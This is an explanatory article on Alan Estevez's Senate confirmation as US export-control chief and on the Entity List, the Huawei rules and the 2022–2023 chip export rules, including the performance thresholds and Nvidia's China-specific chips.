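# Alan Estevez's Senate Confirmation as Head of US Export Controls, and the Chip Rules That Followed

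## What the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security controls

Alan Estevez ran US export controls from the spring of 2022, as Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security. President Joe Biden nominated him in July 2021, the Senate Banking Committee questioned him on 21 September 2021, and the Senate confirmed him on 31 March 2022 after objections from both parties. He had spent 36 years at the Department of Defense and then four at the consulting firm Deloitte, according to his answers to the committee's written follow-up questions, *Questions for Mr. Alan F. Estevez* (2021). He led the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that decides which American goods, software and technical knowledge may be exported, and to whom. Under him, BIS issued the rules of October 2022 and October 2023 that restricted China's access to advanced chips and the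 machines that make them.

Most of what BIS regulates is "dual-use", meaning it has both civilian and military applications. *A Look at the Bureau of Industry and Security*, a briefing sheet from House Foreign Affairs Committee Republicans shortly before the hearing, gives the example of semiconductors, which run cars and phones as well as military jets. Eric Hirschhorn, who ran BIS under President Obama, testified in July 2019 that the Defense Department tries to send American soldiers into battle with the best weapons, while BIS tries to make sure that their opponents do not have them. The Senate Banking Committee's *Export Control Reform Implementation* (2020) records his testimony.

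BIS draws its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The older statute had lapsed, and presidents had kept the controls alive by renewing an emergency declaration every year. ECRA gave the controls a permanent legal basis. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), BIS can require a licence for an export from the United States, for a re-export from one foreign country to another, and for a transfer within a foreign country. BIS can change these regulations quickly because ECRA exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments first. One important rule on the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei took effect on 17 August 2020, three days before it appeared in print. The statute also includes a warning, which Estevez quoted to senators, that controls the United States applies alone to widely available goods generally work less well than those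 it shares with its allies.

Under the U.S. Code's *Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security* (2019), the section that creates the post, the Under Secretary carries out all of the Secretary of Commerce's functions under ECRA. Under the Department of Commerce's *DOO 10-16* (2022), an internal order that took effect twelve days after Estevez's confirmation, the Secretary can still give policy direction and remains responsible for the annual report to Congress. The Under Secretary also investigates whether imports threaten national security (the "Section 232" procedure used for the first Trump administration's steel and aluminium tariffs), exercises powers under the Defense Production Act, and handles Commerce's part in reviewing foreign takeovers of American companies. Two Senate-confirmed assistant secretaries serve under the post, one responsible for export administration and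 the other for enforcement, which had 125 agents in 2021.

The Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs examines the nominee to head the bureau, and the full Senate votes on confirmation. The committee has this role because Senate Rule XXV, which divides subjects among the committees, gives it jurisdiction over export controls. The *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* lists "Export controls" among the Banking Committee's subjects, next to export promotion. The Commerce Committee's list includes interstate commerce, shipping and communications but not export controls, and the Foreign Relations Committee's list doesn't include them either.

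### The Entity List

BIS's best-known instrument is the Entity List, a public list of foreign companies, institutes and individuals to whom specified exports need a licence. BIS publishes the list, but the End-User Review Committee, not the Under Secretary alone, decides who goes on it. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the procedure. Any member department can propose a name, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. Adding a company takes a majority vote, but removing one or changing its entry must be unanimous. A department that loses a vote can appeal to a more senior interagency committee, then to a review board, and finally to the President.

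The committee needs far less evidence to list a company than a criminal conviction would require. It must have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy. A company can therefore be listed for risk alone. When BIS listed 38 more Huawei affiliates in August 2020, it argued that Huawei would otherwise use them to evade its own listing. The grounds for listing are also broad. In December 2020 the committee listed the drone maker DJI and three others over surveillance or genetic collection tied to human rights abuses, or exports that aided repressive regimes, and it listed a construction company for building up disputed outposts in the South China Sea.

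Once a company is on the list, exporters must check the company's entry to see what needs a licence. Usually this is everything "subject to the EAR", including goods that could otherwise go to China without one. The requirement applies whenever the listed company is a party to the deal as buyer, intermediary, recipient or end user. For these deals, the Bureau of Industry and Security allows almost none of the standing exceptions that let exporters ship to other customers without applying for a licence.

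A listing is narrower than a financial sanction, however. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Huawei Entity List Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2020) confirms that Americans may pay Huawei, accept its payments and import its phones. But they need a licence to send a phone back to Huawei, even after a repair.

The entry also sets how officials will treat an application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless there is a strong reason to grant it, while under case-by-case review they weigh it on its merits. Officials can approve applications under either policy, and critics of BIS focused on this. Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee complained that less than 1% of exports to China needed a licence and that BIS approved essentially every application. The first figure is weak evidence of laxity, since most traded goods have no military use. The approval rate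 is stronger evidence, although exporters who expect a refusal may not apply.

A company can ask to be removed from the list by writing to the committee's chair with its reasons. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) added this right to the EAR and also widened the grounds for listing. The departments vote on the request as they would on one of their own proposals, and the company cannot appeal the result through the EAR's ordinary procedure. Removal requires a unanimous vote, so one department can keep a company on the list unless a higher body overrules it. Ben Gurion University in Israel went on the list in February 1997 and came off in December 2020 after requesting removal. Huawei's removal would be harder because Congress attached extra conditions to it in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020.

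### A chip made in Taiwan

The Entity List has a gap because it covers only items subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These are American goods wherever they are, foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled American content, and foreign goods covered by a foreign direct product rule. If a factory in Taiwan uses American equipment to make a chip for Huawei, the chip is foreign-made and may contain no American parts. Without such parts, it is subject to the EAR only if a foreign direct product rule covers it.

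Before May 2020, the factory could generally ship the chip without a US license. A foreign direct product rule already existed, but whether it applied depended on the type of American technology, the type of product and the destination country, and it covered products under national security or military-type controls. It did not cover an ordinary phone chip. Huawei's place on the Entity List made no difference because the chip was not subject to the EAR.

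BIS closed part of the gap on 15 May 2020 with a rule in the Federal Register (2020) aimed at Huawei and its listed affiliates. The rule required a licence for a chip if Huawei had produced or developed the design and if the essential equipment in the factory that made it was the product of specified American technology or software. This covered chips that Huawei designed itself and sent out for manufacture, but Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, even if the same factory made them on the same machines.

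The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), the rule of 17 August, removed the condition about design. It covers a chip from such a factory "no matter from whose design", provided the seller knows that Huawei is a party to the deal or that the chip will go into something Huawei makes, buys or orders. Commenters had pointed out that Huawei could still obtain chips under the May version, and that a factory could not easily tell whose design it was using because several companies often contribute to one design.

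| Rule in force | Chip designed by Huawei | Chip designed by another company |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 May 2020 | Generally no licence | Generally no licence |
| 15 May to 16 August 2020 | Licence needed | Generally no licence |
| From 17 August 2020 | Licence needed | Licence needed |

*(Huawei orders the chip in every case. Chips already in production when a new rule took effect had until mid-September 2020 to ship.)*

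The August rule is broad in other ways. Equipment counts if it is essential to any stage of production, including testing, and so does a machine built outside the United States from American technology. An industry association asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to leave out older analogue and radio chips, and BIS refused. A supplier also cannot easily avoid the rule by claiming ignorance. If a chipmaker knows that some of its chips will reach Huawei through a customer, but not which ones, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022) tells it to ask the customer, and to get a licence for the whole shipment if the customer does not answer.

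All of this is possible because chip factories outside the United States depend on American tools. BIS used that dependence again in October 2022.

### Huawei and SMIC in September 2021

When Estevez came before the committee, Huawei had been on the Entity List for more than two years. BIS listed it with 68 affiliates in May 2019, citing a federal indictment that alleged, among other things, sanctions violations involving Iran. Two later rounds of listings brought the total to 153 entities. For the first fifteen months, a temporary general licence let companies maintain existing Huawei networks and phones. BIS let it lapse in August 2020, keeping only a narrow exemption for cybersecurity research and the disclosure of vulnerabilities.

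Estevez told the Senate Banking Committee in written answers that the licensing policy was case-by-case review for items that can support only equipment below the 5G level, such as 4G, and a presumption of denial for the rest. The August 2020 rule is narrower. It grants case-by-case review only to foreign-produced items below 5G, and Huawei's entry sets a presumption of denial for other goods. But BIS also wrote in the rule that it meant to treat American and foreign goods comparably, so it is hard to tell how much the difference mattered in practice.

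Gallagher (2022), in *U.S. Restrictions on Huawei Technologies*, a study for Congress's research service, reports that Commerce approved licences for at least $61 billion in exports to Huawei between 9 November 2020 and 20 April 2021, a period that spans the Trump and Biden administrations. Companies may have shipped much less than the licences allowed. The figure became public only in October 2021, a month after the hearing. By the time of the hearing, senators already knew of approvals from August 2021 for chips for in-vehicle screens and sensors, which Commerce defended as less sophisticated than 5G chips.

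The Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest contract chipmaker, meaning it manufactures chips that other companies design. The Bureau of Industry and Security added SMIC and ten related companies to the Entity List on 18 December 2020. Its notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which draws civilian technology into military use, and evidence of dealings between SMIC and companies of concern in the Chinese military industry.

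SMIC got more lenient terms than Huawei. Every item subject to the EAR needed a licence, but the presumption of denial covered only items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below. (Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing by a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer, denser chips.) Officials would review everything else case by case. On a plain reading, a machine that can make both older chips and 10-nanometre ones is not "uniquely required" for the latter, so the presumption does not cover it.

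Commerce presented the 10-nanometre limit as a precaution. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020), an official told reporters that SMIC was then making mostly older chips and would need an American tool to reach production at 10 nanometres or below. The official called the limit a "forward-looking technology redline".

### Emerging and foundational technologies

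Unlike company listings, which target individual buyers, Section 1758 of ECRA targets technologies. It requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and to control their export. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread. Designating a technology as emerging can also make foreign investments in American companies that work on it subject to mandatory review.

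Hirschhorn told senators in 2019 why emerging and foundational technologies would be hard to control. Regulators come to an emerging technology too early. Until someone applies it in fairly specific ways, they cannot write a rule precise enough to be fair to exporters, and a broad rule may drive research abroad. They may come to a foundational technology too late, because it is already in wide use and usually on sale outside the United States. His example was older generations of chips. If the United States cut off its own sales to China, allies might not follow, and China would then buy elsewhere. He did not rule out controlling such chips, but said Washington should not fool itself about the difficulty.

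Patrick Toomey of Pennsylvania, the senior Republican on the Banking Committee in 2021, was less patient. He wrote to Estevez that three years after ECRA became law, the only action on foundational technologies had been a request for public comment dated 27 August 2020.

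## The hearing, the written answers and the delayed vote

Estevez had spent most of his career supplying the American military. He was a program manager at the Army's Strategic Logistics Agency and later became Assistant Secretary of Defense for logistics and readiness. He was the first career official to hold that post, according to *New BIS chief confirmed as export control work ramps up*, a notice from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. From 2013 to 2017 he was principal deputy in the office that buys the military's weapons.

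Estevez's closest experience to export control was on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), where he represented the Pentagon under President Obama. CFIUS reviews foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks. CFIUS and BIS face much the same problem, since a foreign buyer can get a technology by buying either the product or the company that makes it.

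Estevez had said little in public about China. Alper and Freifeld (2021), in *Senator Cotton delays vote on Biden's pick for powerful China job*, reported that many industry watchers considered him a safe bet. Freifeld (2022) attributed this partly to his limited record. Opponents could find little in it to attack, but senators also had little to judge him by, and several used the confirmation process to get commitments from him.

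### The hearing of 21 September 2021

Estevez shared the hearing with Thea Kendler, a Justice Department prosecutor nominated to run export licensing under him, and with two Treasury nominees. The committee's chairman, Sherrod Brown of Ohio, was brief and friendly. His statement, *These Nominees Are Prepared to Protect U.S. Interests at Home and Abroad* (Brown, 2021), had one sentence on policy, about an effective export control regime that would serve security, foreign policy and the economy. Its other remarks about Estevez summarized his career.

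Toomey spent most of his time on a Democratic spending bill and one of the Treasury nominees. In *Opening Statement*, Toomey (2021) also said that BIS can "reshape the supply chains of entire industries", so it has to protect national security without unduly harming American companies. He told Estevez to prioritize emerging and foundational technologies. He wanted the Section 232 tariffs on imported metals removed, and asked whether anyone really thought a Volvo station wagon was a threat to national security. House Republicans were complaining at the time that BIS approved nearly everything, but Toomey was at least as worried about controls and tariffs that went too far.

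Estevez described the job much as Hirschhorn had in 2019, as the counterpart of his own work on weapons at the Pentagon. In *Opening Statement of Alan Estevez* (Estevez, 2021), he promised to use all the bureau's powers under ECRA "appropriately", to cooperate with allies where existing international arrangements gave too little protection, and to "aggressively detect violations" of the controls.

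Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, pressed Estevez on Huawei. Estevez called the company a national security threat and said he saw "no reason that Huawei would come off the entity list, unless things change". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had already taken the same position, according to *U.S. Commerce nominees vow to keep key tech out of China's hands*, a Bloomberg story carried by Air Freight News.

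Honor, a phone brand that Huawei sold in November 2020, was a harder question. Huawei attributed the sale to a "persistent unavailability of technical elements" for its phones. While Honor was part of Huawei, suppliers needed a licence to sell it chips made with American tools. The sale removed that requirement because Honor itself was not on the Entity List. Michael McCaul and 13 other House Republicans asked Raimondo to have Honor listed, arguing that the sale was a way to evade export controls. They described the buyer as a state-led consortium in which the government of Shenzhen held a majority, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, China Task Force Members Ask for Honor Device Co*.

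Estevez promised Hagerty only that he would "look at" Honor. He said he had seen "previous manoeuvres by the Chinese" but lacked the information for a full picture, according to Reuters' *Joe Biden's nominee for key China export post*. His answer was cautious, but he could hardly have promised more because a committee of several departments votes on listings.

Estevez sounded sympathetic to Toomey's view of the tariffs, saying that Section 232 "shouldn't be used willy-nilly". When Toomey asked in writing whether the steel and aluminium tariffs should be removed, Estevez gave no view of his own and answered that the administration was reviewing them and talking to the European Union about excess capacity in both metals.

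### The written answers

After a hearing, senators can send a nominee written questions, and the answers become part of the official record. The Senate Banking Committee gave Estevez until noon on 28 September to answer 39 questions, 27 of them from Toomey. Toomey's last question was who had helped Estevez write the answers. Estevez replied that he had been "an active participant", with help from staff at Commerce and other agencies.

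That help is evident from Kendler's replies, also published by the Senate Banking Committee (2021). She received many of the same questions, and long stretches of her answers match his almost word for word. It is safer to read both sets as the administration's position, which the nominees were willing to sign, than as evidence of what either personally thought.

Estevez made two commitments without qualification. He wrote "Yes" when Toomey asked whether he would consult industry and keep an open channel to the business community. He gave the same answer when Toomey asked whether he would commit to a process that, "except in extraordinary circumstances", gave companies and others a reasonable chance to comment on rules, with adequate notice and time to comply.

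The second promise matters more, because Estevez agreed to something ECRA did not require. But Toomey had written the exception into the question, and neither man defined "extraordinary". An official who believed a rule was urgent for national security could skip the comments and still claim to have kept the promise.

#### Emerging and foundational technologies

Estevez also said he would "prioritize" identifying and controlling emerging and foundational technologies, and would make every effort to do so in a timely manner. He gave no date or number of technologies. When Toomey asked what steps he would take to speed up the work, Estevez listed the factors that Section 1758 already tells officials to consider, which he had also listed two answers earlier. Asked why BIS had done so little in three years, he said he had not worked there and did not have the information to judge.

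He was more forthcoming about foundational technologies that other countries also sell. Like Hirschhorn, he expected American controls alone to be less effective where foreign suppliers exist. He added that some of these technologies had once been under international controls, which governments dropped because the goods had become so widely available. He concluded that changes should be "carefully calibrated", which is in some tension with a promise to move quickly.

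Toomey also asked whether BIS had enough technical expertise for the task. Estevez said that, based on public information, he saw "no reason to doubt" that it did, and that he would also draw on experts elsewhere in government.

#### Allies and unilateral controls

Toomey worried that if the United States imposed controls alone, companies would move their research, and eventually their production, abroad. He said strict American controls had helped foreign competitors grow in machine tools, commercial space and thermal imaging. He asked under what circumstances Estevez would apply a control unilaterally.

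Estevez quoted ECRA's caution about unilateral controls and added that they should be tied directly to an important security or foreign policy concern, and that BIS should use them when effective controls with other countries "cannot be achieved". This makes acting alone a fallback, but it leaves open how long BIS should negotiate before concluding that allies will not join, and whether it may act first to prompt them to follow. Kendler gave the same written answer, but she had sounded readier to act alone at the hearing, where she said she "wouldn't hesitate" to impose unilateral controls if they were needed to keep American technology from human rights abusers.

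His answer on allies was more detailed, though he could promise only to seek their cooperation, since no American official can commit a foreign government. In the established international regimes, governments agree on common lists of goods to control. Estevez wrote that where these regimes could not deliver what the United States wanted, BIS should work with smaller groups of like-minded countries and talk directly with the countries that supply the technology. He backed the export control working group of the new US–EU Trade and Technology Council. He also said he would seek an understanding with allies on how to treat licence applications, and try to get them to consider BIS's lists of restricted companies when deciding on their own exports.

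#### Huawei and the foreign direct product rule

Toomey took up the phrase "unless things change" and asked what would have to change. Estevez listed his concerns about Huawei (alleged sanctions violations, ties to the Chinese military, human rights abuses and theft of intellectual property) but did not name a condition. He wrote that, based on the public information he had, he saw no reason to remove the company.

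He then promised that BIS would follow the regulations on removal and the extra conditions in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020. According to a fact sheet from Representative Fitzgerald's office, that provision is meant to keep Huawei on the list until it no longer threatens national security. Estevez's answer is firm in tone, but it commits BIS only to what the law already required.

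Tim Scott, a Republican from South Carolina, asked whether the foreign direct product rule had cut Huawei off from critical technology and stopped its 5G equipment from spreading in partner countries. Estevez explained what the rule covered, called it "an important tool" and promised to make sure that companies complied with it, but he did not say whether it had worked. Scott also asked for benchmarks for dealing with military-civil fusion. Estevez expressed concern about it but gave no benchmarks.

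Toomey raised a side effect of the listing. In 2020 BIS had let companies share some low-level technology with Huawei to write technical standards, but he pointed out that confusion remained. Nokia had just suspended its work with the O-RAN Alliance, which writes standards for mobile networks, because some other participants were on the Entity List. Toomey feared that Western companies would leave standard-setting to Chinese ones. Estevez replied that Commerce was preparing a clarification and that, as far as he knew, it had never penalised anyone over standards work.

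#### What Congress could see

Estevez was most guarded about licensing data. ECRA protects the information that companies submit in licence applications, and he wrote that BIS would release it when the chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction properly requested it. Toomey had asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether the response to a request would depend on who made it. Estevez wrote neither, but for licensing data his explanation amounts to a yes.

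Toomey, as the senior Republican on the committee, was one of the people who could make such a request. Even so, Estevez did not say "yes" when Toomey asked him to comply fully and on time with his requests, or to make himself and his staff available to testify. Toomey also asked for quarterly classified summaries of decisions on technology controls, and for some other yardstick if Estevez refused. Estevez offered to "work diligently to respond" to requests, consistent with the executive branch's legal obligations. Scott asked him to volunteer data regularly and got the same answer. Ordinary senators therefore had no assurance of seeing who was getting licences to sell to Huawei.

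#### SMIC and chipmaking tools

None of the written questions to either nominee mentions SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker that BIS had listed nine months earlier. The questions about semiconductors mainly concerned the US shortage. Brown asked about the shortage, which had hit manufacturers in Ohio, and Toomey asked about BIS's part in a proposed $52 billion subsidy programme. Toomey also urged Estevez to work with the governments of countries that supply semiconductors, but nobody asked in writing whether BIS should restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China.

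The Bloomberg story mentions SMIC only as background. The full 104-page transcript in the Senate Banking Committee's *Nominations of Alan F. Estevez, Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022) (S. Hrg. 117-317) would show whether any senator mentioned the company aloud.

### The committee vote and the two objections

The Senate Banking Committee met on 5 October 2021 to vote on nine nominees, according to its *Executive Session* (2021). It sent Estevez, Kendler and the two Treasury nominees who had shared their hearing to the full Senate with a favourable report, and deadlocked on others (Hill, *Senate Panel Clears 2 Biden Treasury Picks, Ties On Others*, 2021). The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2021) gives the result for Estevez but not the vote count.

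Part of the vote count can still be worked out. The Senate was split 50–50 and each party had half the committee's seats. A tie would not have produced a favourable report. Robert Menendez of New Jersey, a Democrat, came out against Estevez, so if he voted no and every member took part, at least two Republicans must have voted yes. Toomey may have been one of them. In *Banking Committee Markup of Nominees* (Toomey, 2021), he named five people he would oppose that day. Estevez was not among them, but Toomey did not say the list was complete.

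The nomination then stalled. The Senate can confirm officials quickly if all 100 senators consent, so any one senator can block this route by refusing, which is called a hold. The majority leader can still bring the nominee to a vote, but that uses floor time the majority may want for other things. Senators often place holds to get something unrelated to the nominee. In the same weeks, Ted Cruz of Texas was holding up other Biden nominees over a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany.

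#### Menendez and firearms

Menendez's objection concerned gun exports, not China. In March 2020 the Trump administration had moved export licensing for semi-automatic pistols, assault rifles and related firearms from the State Department to Commerce. The move ended the requirement to let Congress review such sales in advance. Biden had promised as a candidate to reverse it. Menendez, who also chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, asked Estevez in writing whether the president had personally made a decision, why Commerce was not alerting Congress to pending sales, and how many of these weapons it had licensed and to which countries.

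Estevez gave the same answer to all four of Menendez's questions. He traced the transfer back to the Obama administration and argued that it had not freed any firearms from control. He wrote that exporters generally still needed a licence and that the Defense and State Departments still reviewed applications. He did not address Biden's promise, notice to Congress or the number of weapons. As a nominee, he could not have settled the first of these on the president's behalf, but he could have asked for the licensing figures, since Commerce issued the licences and its staff were helping him with his answers. Menendez complained publicly of "non-answers" and refused to let the nomination be fast-tracked.

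#### The Cotton–Hagerty letter

Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, added his own hold on 14 October. One of his staff told Alper and Freifeld that Cotton had not had a chance to question Estevez and would wait for written replies. *Cotton, Hagerty Demand that Estevez Confirm Chinese Communist Party Threat* (2021), published by Cotton's office, contains the full text of his letter, which Hagerty also signed. The senators told Estevez to begin his answer with "Yes" or "No" whenever they asked for a commitment.

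They asked whether Estevez would commit to stronger restrictions on exporting semiconductor software and tools to China, a subject missing from the committee's written questions. They meant the design software that engineers use to lay out chips, and extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on them. The commitment they wanted included a review of American policy on both.

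They also asked whether using the foreign direct product rule on Huawei had been a security success at limited cost to American industry. If Estevez thought so, they wanted him to review whether to extend it to every Chinese company on the Entity List with links to the military or to human rights violations. An extension would mean much wider use of a power that BIS had built around one company.

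Other questions concerned how BIS worked. Cotton and Hagerty wanted faster work on the lists of emerging and foundational technologies, with regular briefings for their offices. They asked whether BIS had the secure rooms and classified networks that other national security agencies have, and whether licensing officers would get regular briefings on China's plans for acquiring technology. They offered to recommend think-tank scholars to brief Estevez before his confirmation. They now asked directly whether he thought Honor belonged on the Entity List. They also asked about Huawei's cloud services and Chinese technology companies' role in surveilling Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

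Freifeld reported that Cotton dropped his opposition in November, after Estevez said he would "aggressively" police technology exports to China. Her account does not cover Estevez's replies on design software, lithography machines or the direct product rule. The one word she quotes is weak evidence that he conceded anything, because he had already promised in his opening statement to detect violations "aggressively".

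### Confirmation

Menendez held out more than four months longer, so most of the delay was over guns. He gave way on 31 March 2022, after what Freifeld described as progress on firearms oversight. He said Raimondo and her team had "engaged constructively" on the issues he had raised. Neither his statement nor Freifeld's report gives the terms.

The Senate confirmed Estevez the same day, probably without a roll call. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2022) gives the yeas and nays for two judges confirmed that day but lists no count for Estevez. This is consistent with a voice vote or unanimous consent, and it leaves no tally of which senators supported him in the end.

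The job had grown while he waited. Russia had invaded Ukraine in February, and BIS officials had helped bring together 33 countries that were restricting exports to Russia. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official whom many had once expected to get the post, said more was "being expected of the Commerce Department's export control authorities than ever before". Estevez took the oath of office on 19 April 2022.

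## How the October 2022 and October 2023 chip rules work

Estevez had been in office for less than three months when he returned to the Banking Committee for an oversight hearing on 14 July 2022. In *Statement of Alan F. Estevez* (Estevez, 2022), he called himself the country's "Chief Technology Protection Officer" and said BIS was "closely reviewing our approach to China". He did not mention a chip rule. On China, he mostly defended the existing controls, noting that the Entity List had nearly 600 Chinese parties, 107 of them added under Biden.

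Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, came closest to the subject when he asked how BIS kept advanced technology away from the Chinese government. Estevez replied that BIS had cutoff points for the most advanced semiconductors and was doing a complete review of them, according to SIFMA's *SBC Hearing on Oversight of the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2022), a summary by a securities industry association. He told Toomey that BIS had enough authority to control transfers of sensitive technology to China, but told other senators that he could use more technologists and enforcement officers. Gun exports came up again when Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said they had risen 30% since Commerce took over the licensing.

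Six days later, at a House hearing on Russia, Estevez discussed how the controls on Russia could be replicated for China (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Conducting Outreach on New Export Control Regime Focused on China*, 2022). The October rule was part of the same review. When people asked when the review would end, he said it would end "when the Chinese change their behavior", according to *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), the transcript of an event at CNAS, a Washington think tank, three weeks after the rule came out.

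### The two chip thresholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on 7 October 2022. Export controls had traditionally covered technologies that governments agreed were dangerous in anyone's hands. In *Kevin Wolf's Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee*, Wolf called the recent changes novel because they responded to strategic threats from particular countries, China and Russia. BIS argued in the text of the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens.

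A chip needed a licence for China if it met two thresholds at once:

- **Computing speed.** Take the chip's operations per second, in trillions, and multiply by the bit length of each operation. The result had to be 4,800 or more. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so the multiplication puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale.
- **Data transfer rate.** The chip had to be able to exchange 600 gigabytes per second or more with other chips, not counting the usual kinds of working memory.

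The second threshold makes sense for AI because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow links between chips limit the speed of the whole cluster.

The A100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020, met both thresholds. Nvidia gives its speed as 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. The product is the same at 8 bits, where the speed doubles. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but BIS told exporters not to use those figures. The chip's links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Officials would review applications to export such chips under a presumption of denial.

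BIS added a separate test for supercomputers to stop buyers from building one with lesser chips. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops (100 thousand trillion operations per second) at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. Reaching the 64-bit threshold takes about 5,100 A100s, each running at its top 64-bit speed of 19.5 trillion operations per second. If a seller knew a chip was bound for such a machine in China, the sale could need a licence even when the chip itself was under the thresholds.

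### Factories, tools and American engineers

China could also make the chips itself, so BIS restricted the means of production. It put certain advanced chipmaking machines on its control list for China. It also required a licence for anything subject to the EAR, down to a spare part, if the seller knew it would help develop or make chips at a Chinese factory that produces any of the following:

- logic chips, which do the computing, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with "non-planar" transistors, which rise above the chip's surface
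- NAND memory, used for storage, with 128 layers or more
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at 18 nanometres or below

This approach avoided the "uniquely required" weakness in SMIC's Entity List entry, because it depended on what the factory made, not on whether a machine could also make older chips. Sellers of chipmaking equipment and materials needed a licence even if they did not know which chips the factory produced. BIS also restricted parts for Chinese companies that build chipmaking machines, so that China could not easily copy the tools it could no longer buy.

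License applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial. BIS said it would review applications case by case for factories in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries.

The bar on help from "US persons", which took effect on 12 October, went further because it covered goods outside the EAR. An American engineer needed a licence to service a machine at one of these factories even if the machine contained no American technology. ECRA lets BIS control Americans' support for weapons of mass destruction, but the existing controls generally applied only when the person knew about the weapons link. BIS reasoned that military-civil fusion made these links hard to see, so it declared that help with advanced chips "could involve" support for such weapons and required a licence whether or not the person knew of a link.

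BIS expected one of the main parts of the US-person bar to generate only five extra licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 from the chip controls. But application counts leave out engineers who quit instead of applying because they expect a refusal. Estevez told CNAS that he did not know how many people had left their jobs. He conceded that the measure had surprised many, and said he had not been trying to go after "the billing clerk".

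### Three foreign direct product rules

Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the world's advanced chips, so BIS reused the method it had developed for Huawei. The first new foreign direct product rule applies that method to any foreign-made chip that exceeds the thresholds and that the seller knows is going to China. Because the rule depends on the chip's performance and destination, rather than on the buyer as the Huawei rule did, even a Chinese start-up that BIS has not listed cannot have an advanced chip made in Taiwan and shipped home.

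BIS required a licence to send certain Chinese designs for such chips out of China for manufacture if the designer had used software subject to the EAR.

A second rule covers foreign-made items for Chinese supercomputers. The third applies to 28 organisations already on the Entity List, including the surveillance companies SenseTime and Megvii and seven national supercomputing centres. It has no performance threshold, so it can cover quite ordinary foreign-made chips.

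### How the A800 escaped, and how BIS responded

Because a chip had to meet both thresholds to be restricted, Nvidia needed to get under only one. Within weeks it was selling Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the same computing speed but with its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia had a head start because BIS had sent it a letter in August 2022 imposing similar limits on its chips. Nvidia later slowed the links on its faster H100 as well and sold that version in China as the H800.

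Slower links hindered Chinese developers only slightly. In January 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) pointed out to Estevez that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a competitive model on H800s. Estevez did not dispute this. "We had the parameter wrong", he said, according to CSIS's transcript of their conversation, *Reflecting on the Commerce Department’s Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, adding that he had never made a semiconductor and that hardly anyone on his team had either. In 2021 he had written to Toomey that he saw no reason to doubt the bureau's technical expertise.

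The repair came a year after the first rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. BIS removed the transfer rate as a test for chips, as the National Law Review notes, although one of the replies to commenters in the same document says that BIS kept it. Computing speed became "total processing performance". The calculation is essentially the same, but BIS now defined what counts as an operation, since commenters had complained that the industry had no consistent definition. A chip falls into the stricter category if it has either

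- total processing performance of 4,800 or more, or
- total processing performance of 1,600 or more and performance density of 5.92 or more.

Performance density is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It stops companies from avoiding the licence requirement by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. Half an A100 would have a total processing performance of only 2,496, but it would still need a licence because its area would also be halved, leaving its density the same as the full chip's.

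A lower category covers chips with either a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. A new exception lets exporters of some of these chips notify BIS before shipping instead of applying for a licence.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, to fit under the new limits.

| | A100 | A800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
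| Trillions of operations per second × bits | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 |
| Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 400 | 900 |
| **October 2022 thresholds** | **Licence needed** | **Escapes on link speed** | **Would escape on computing speed** |
| Chip area (square millimetres) | 826 | 826 | 814 |
| Performance density | 6.04 | 6.04 | 2.91 |
| **October 2023 thresholds** | **Licence needed** | **Licence needed** | **Escapes both categories** |

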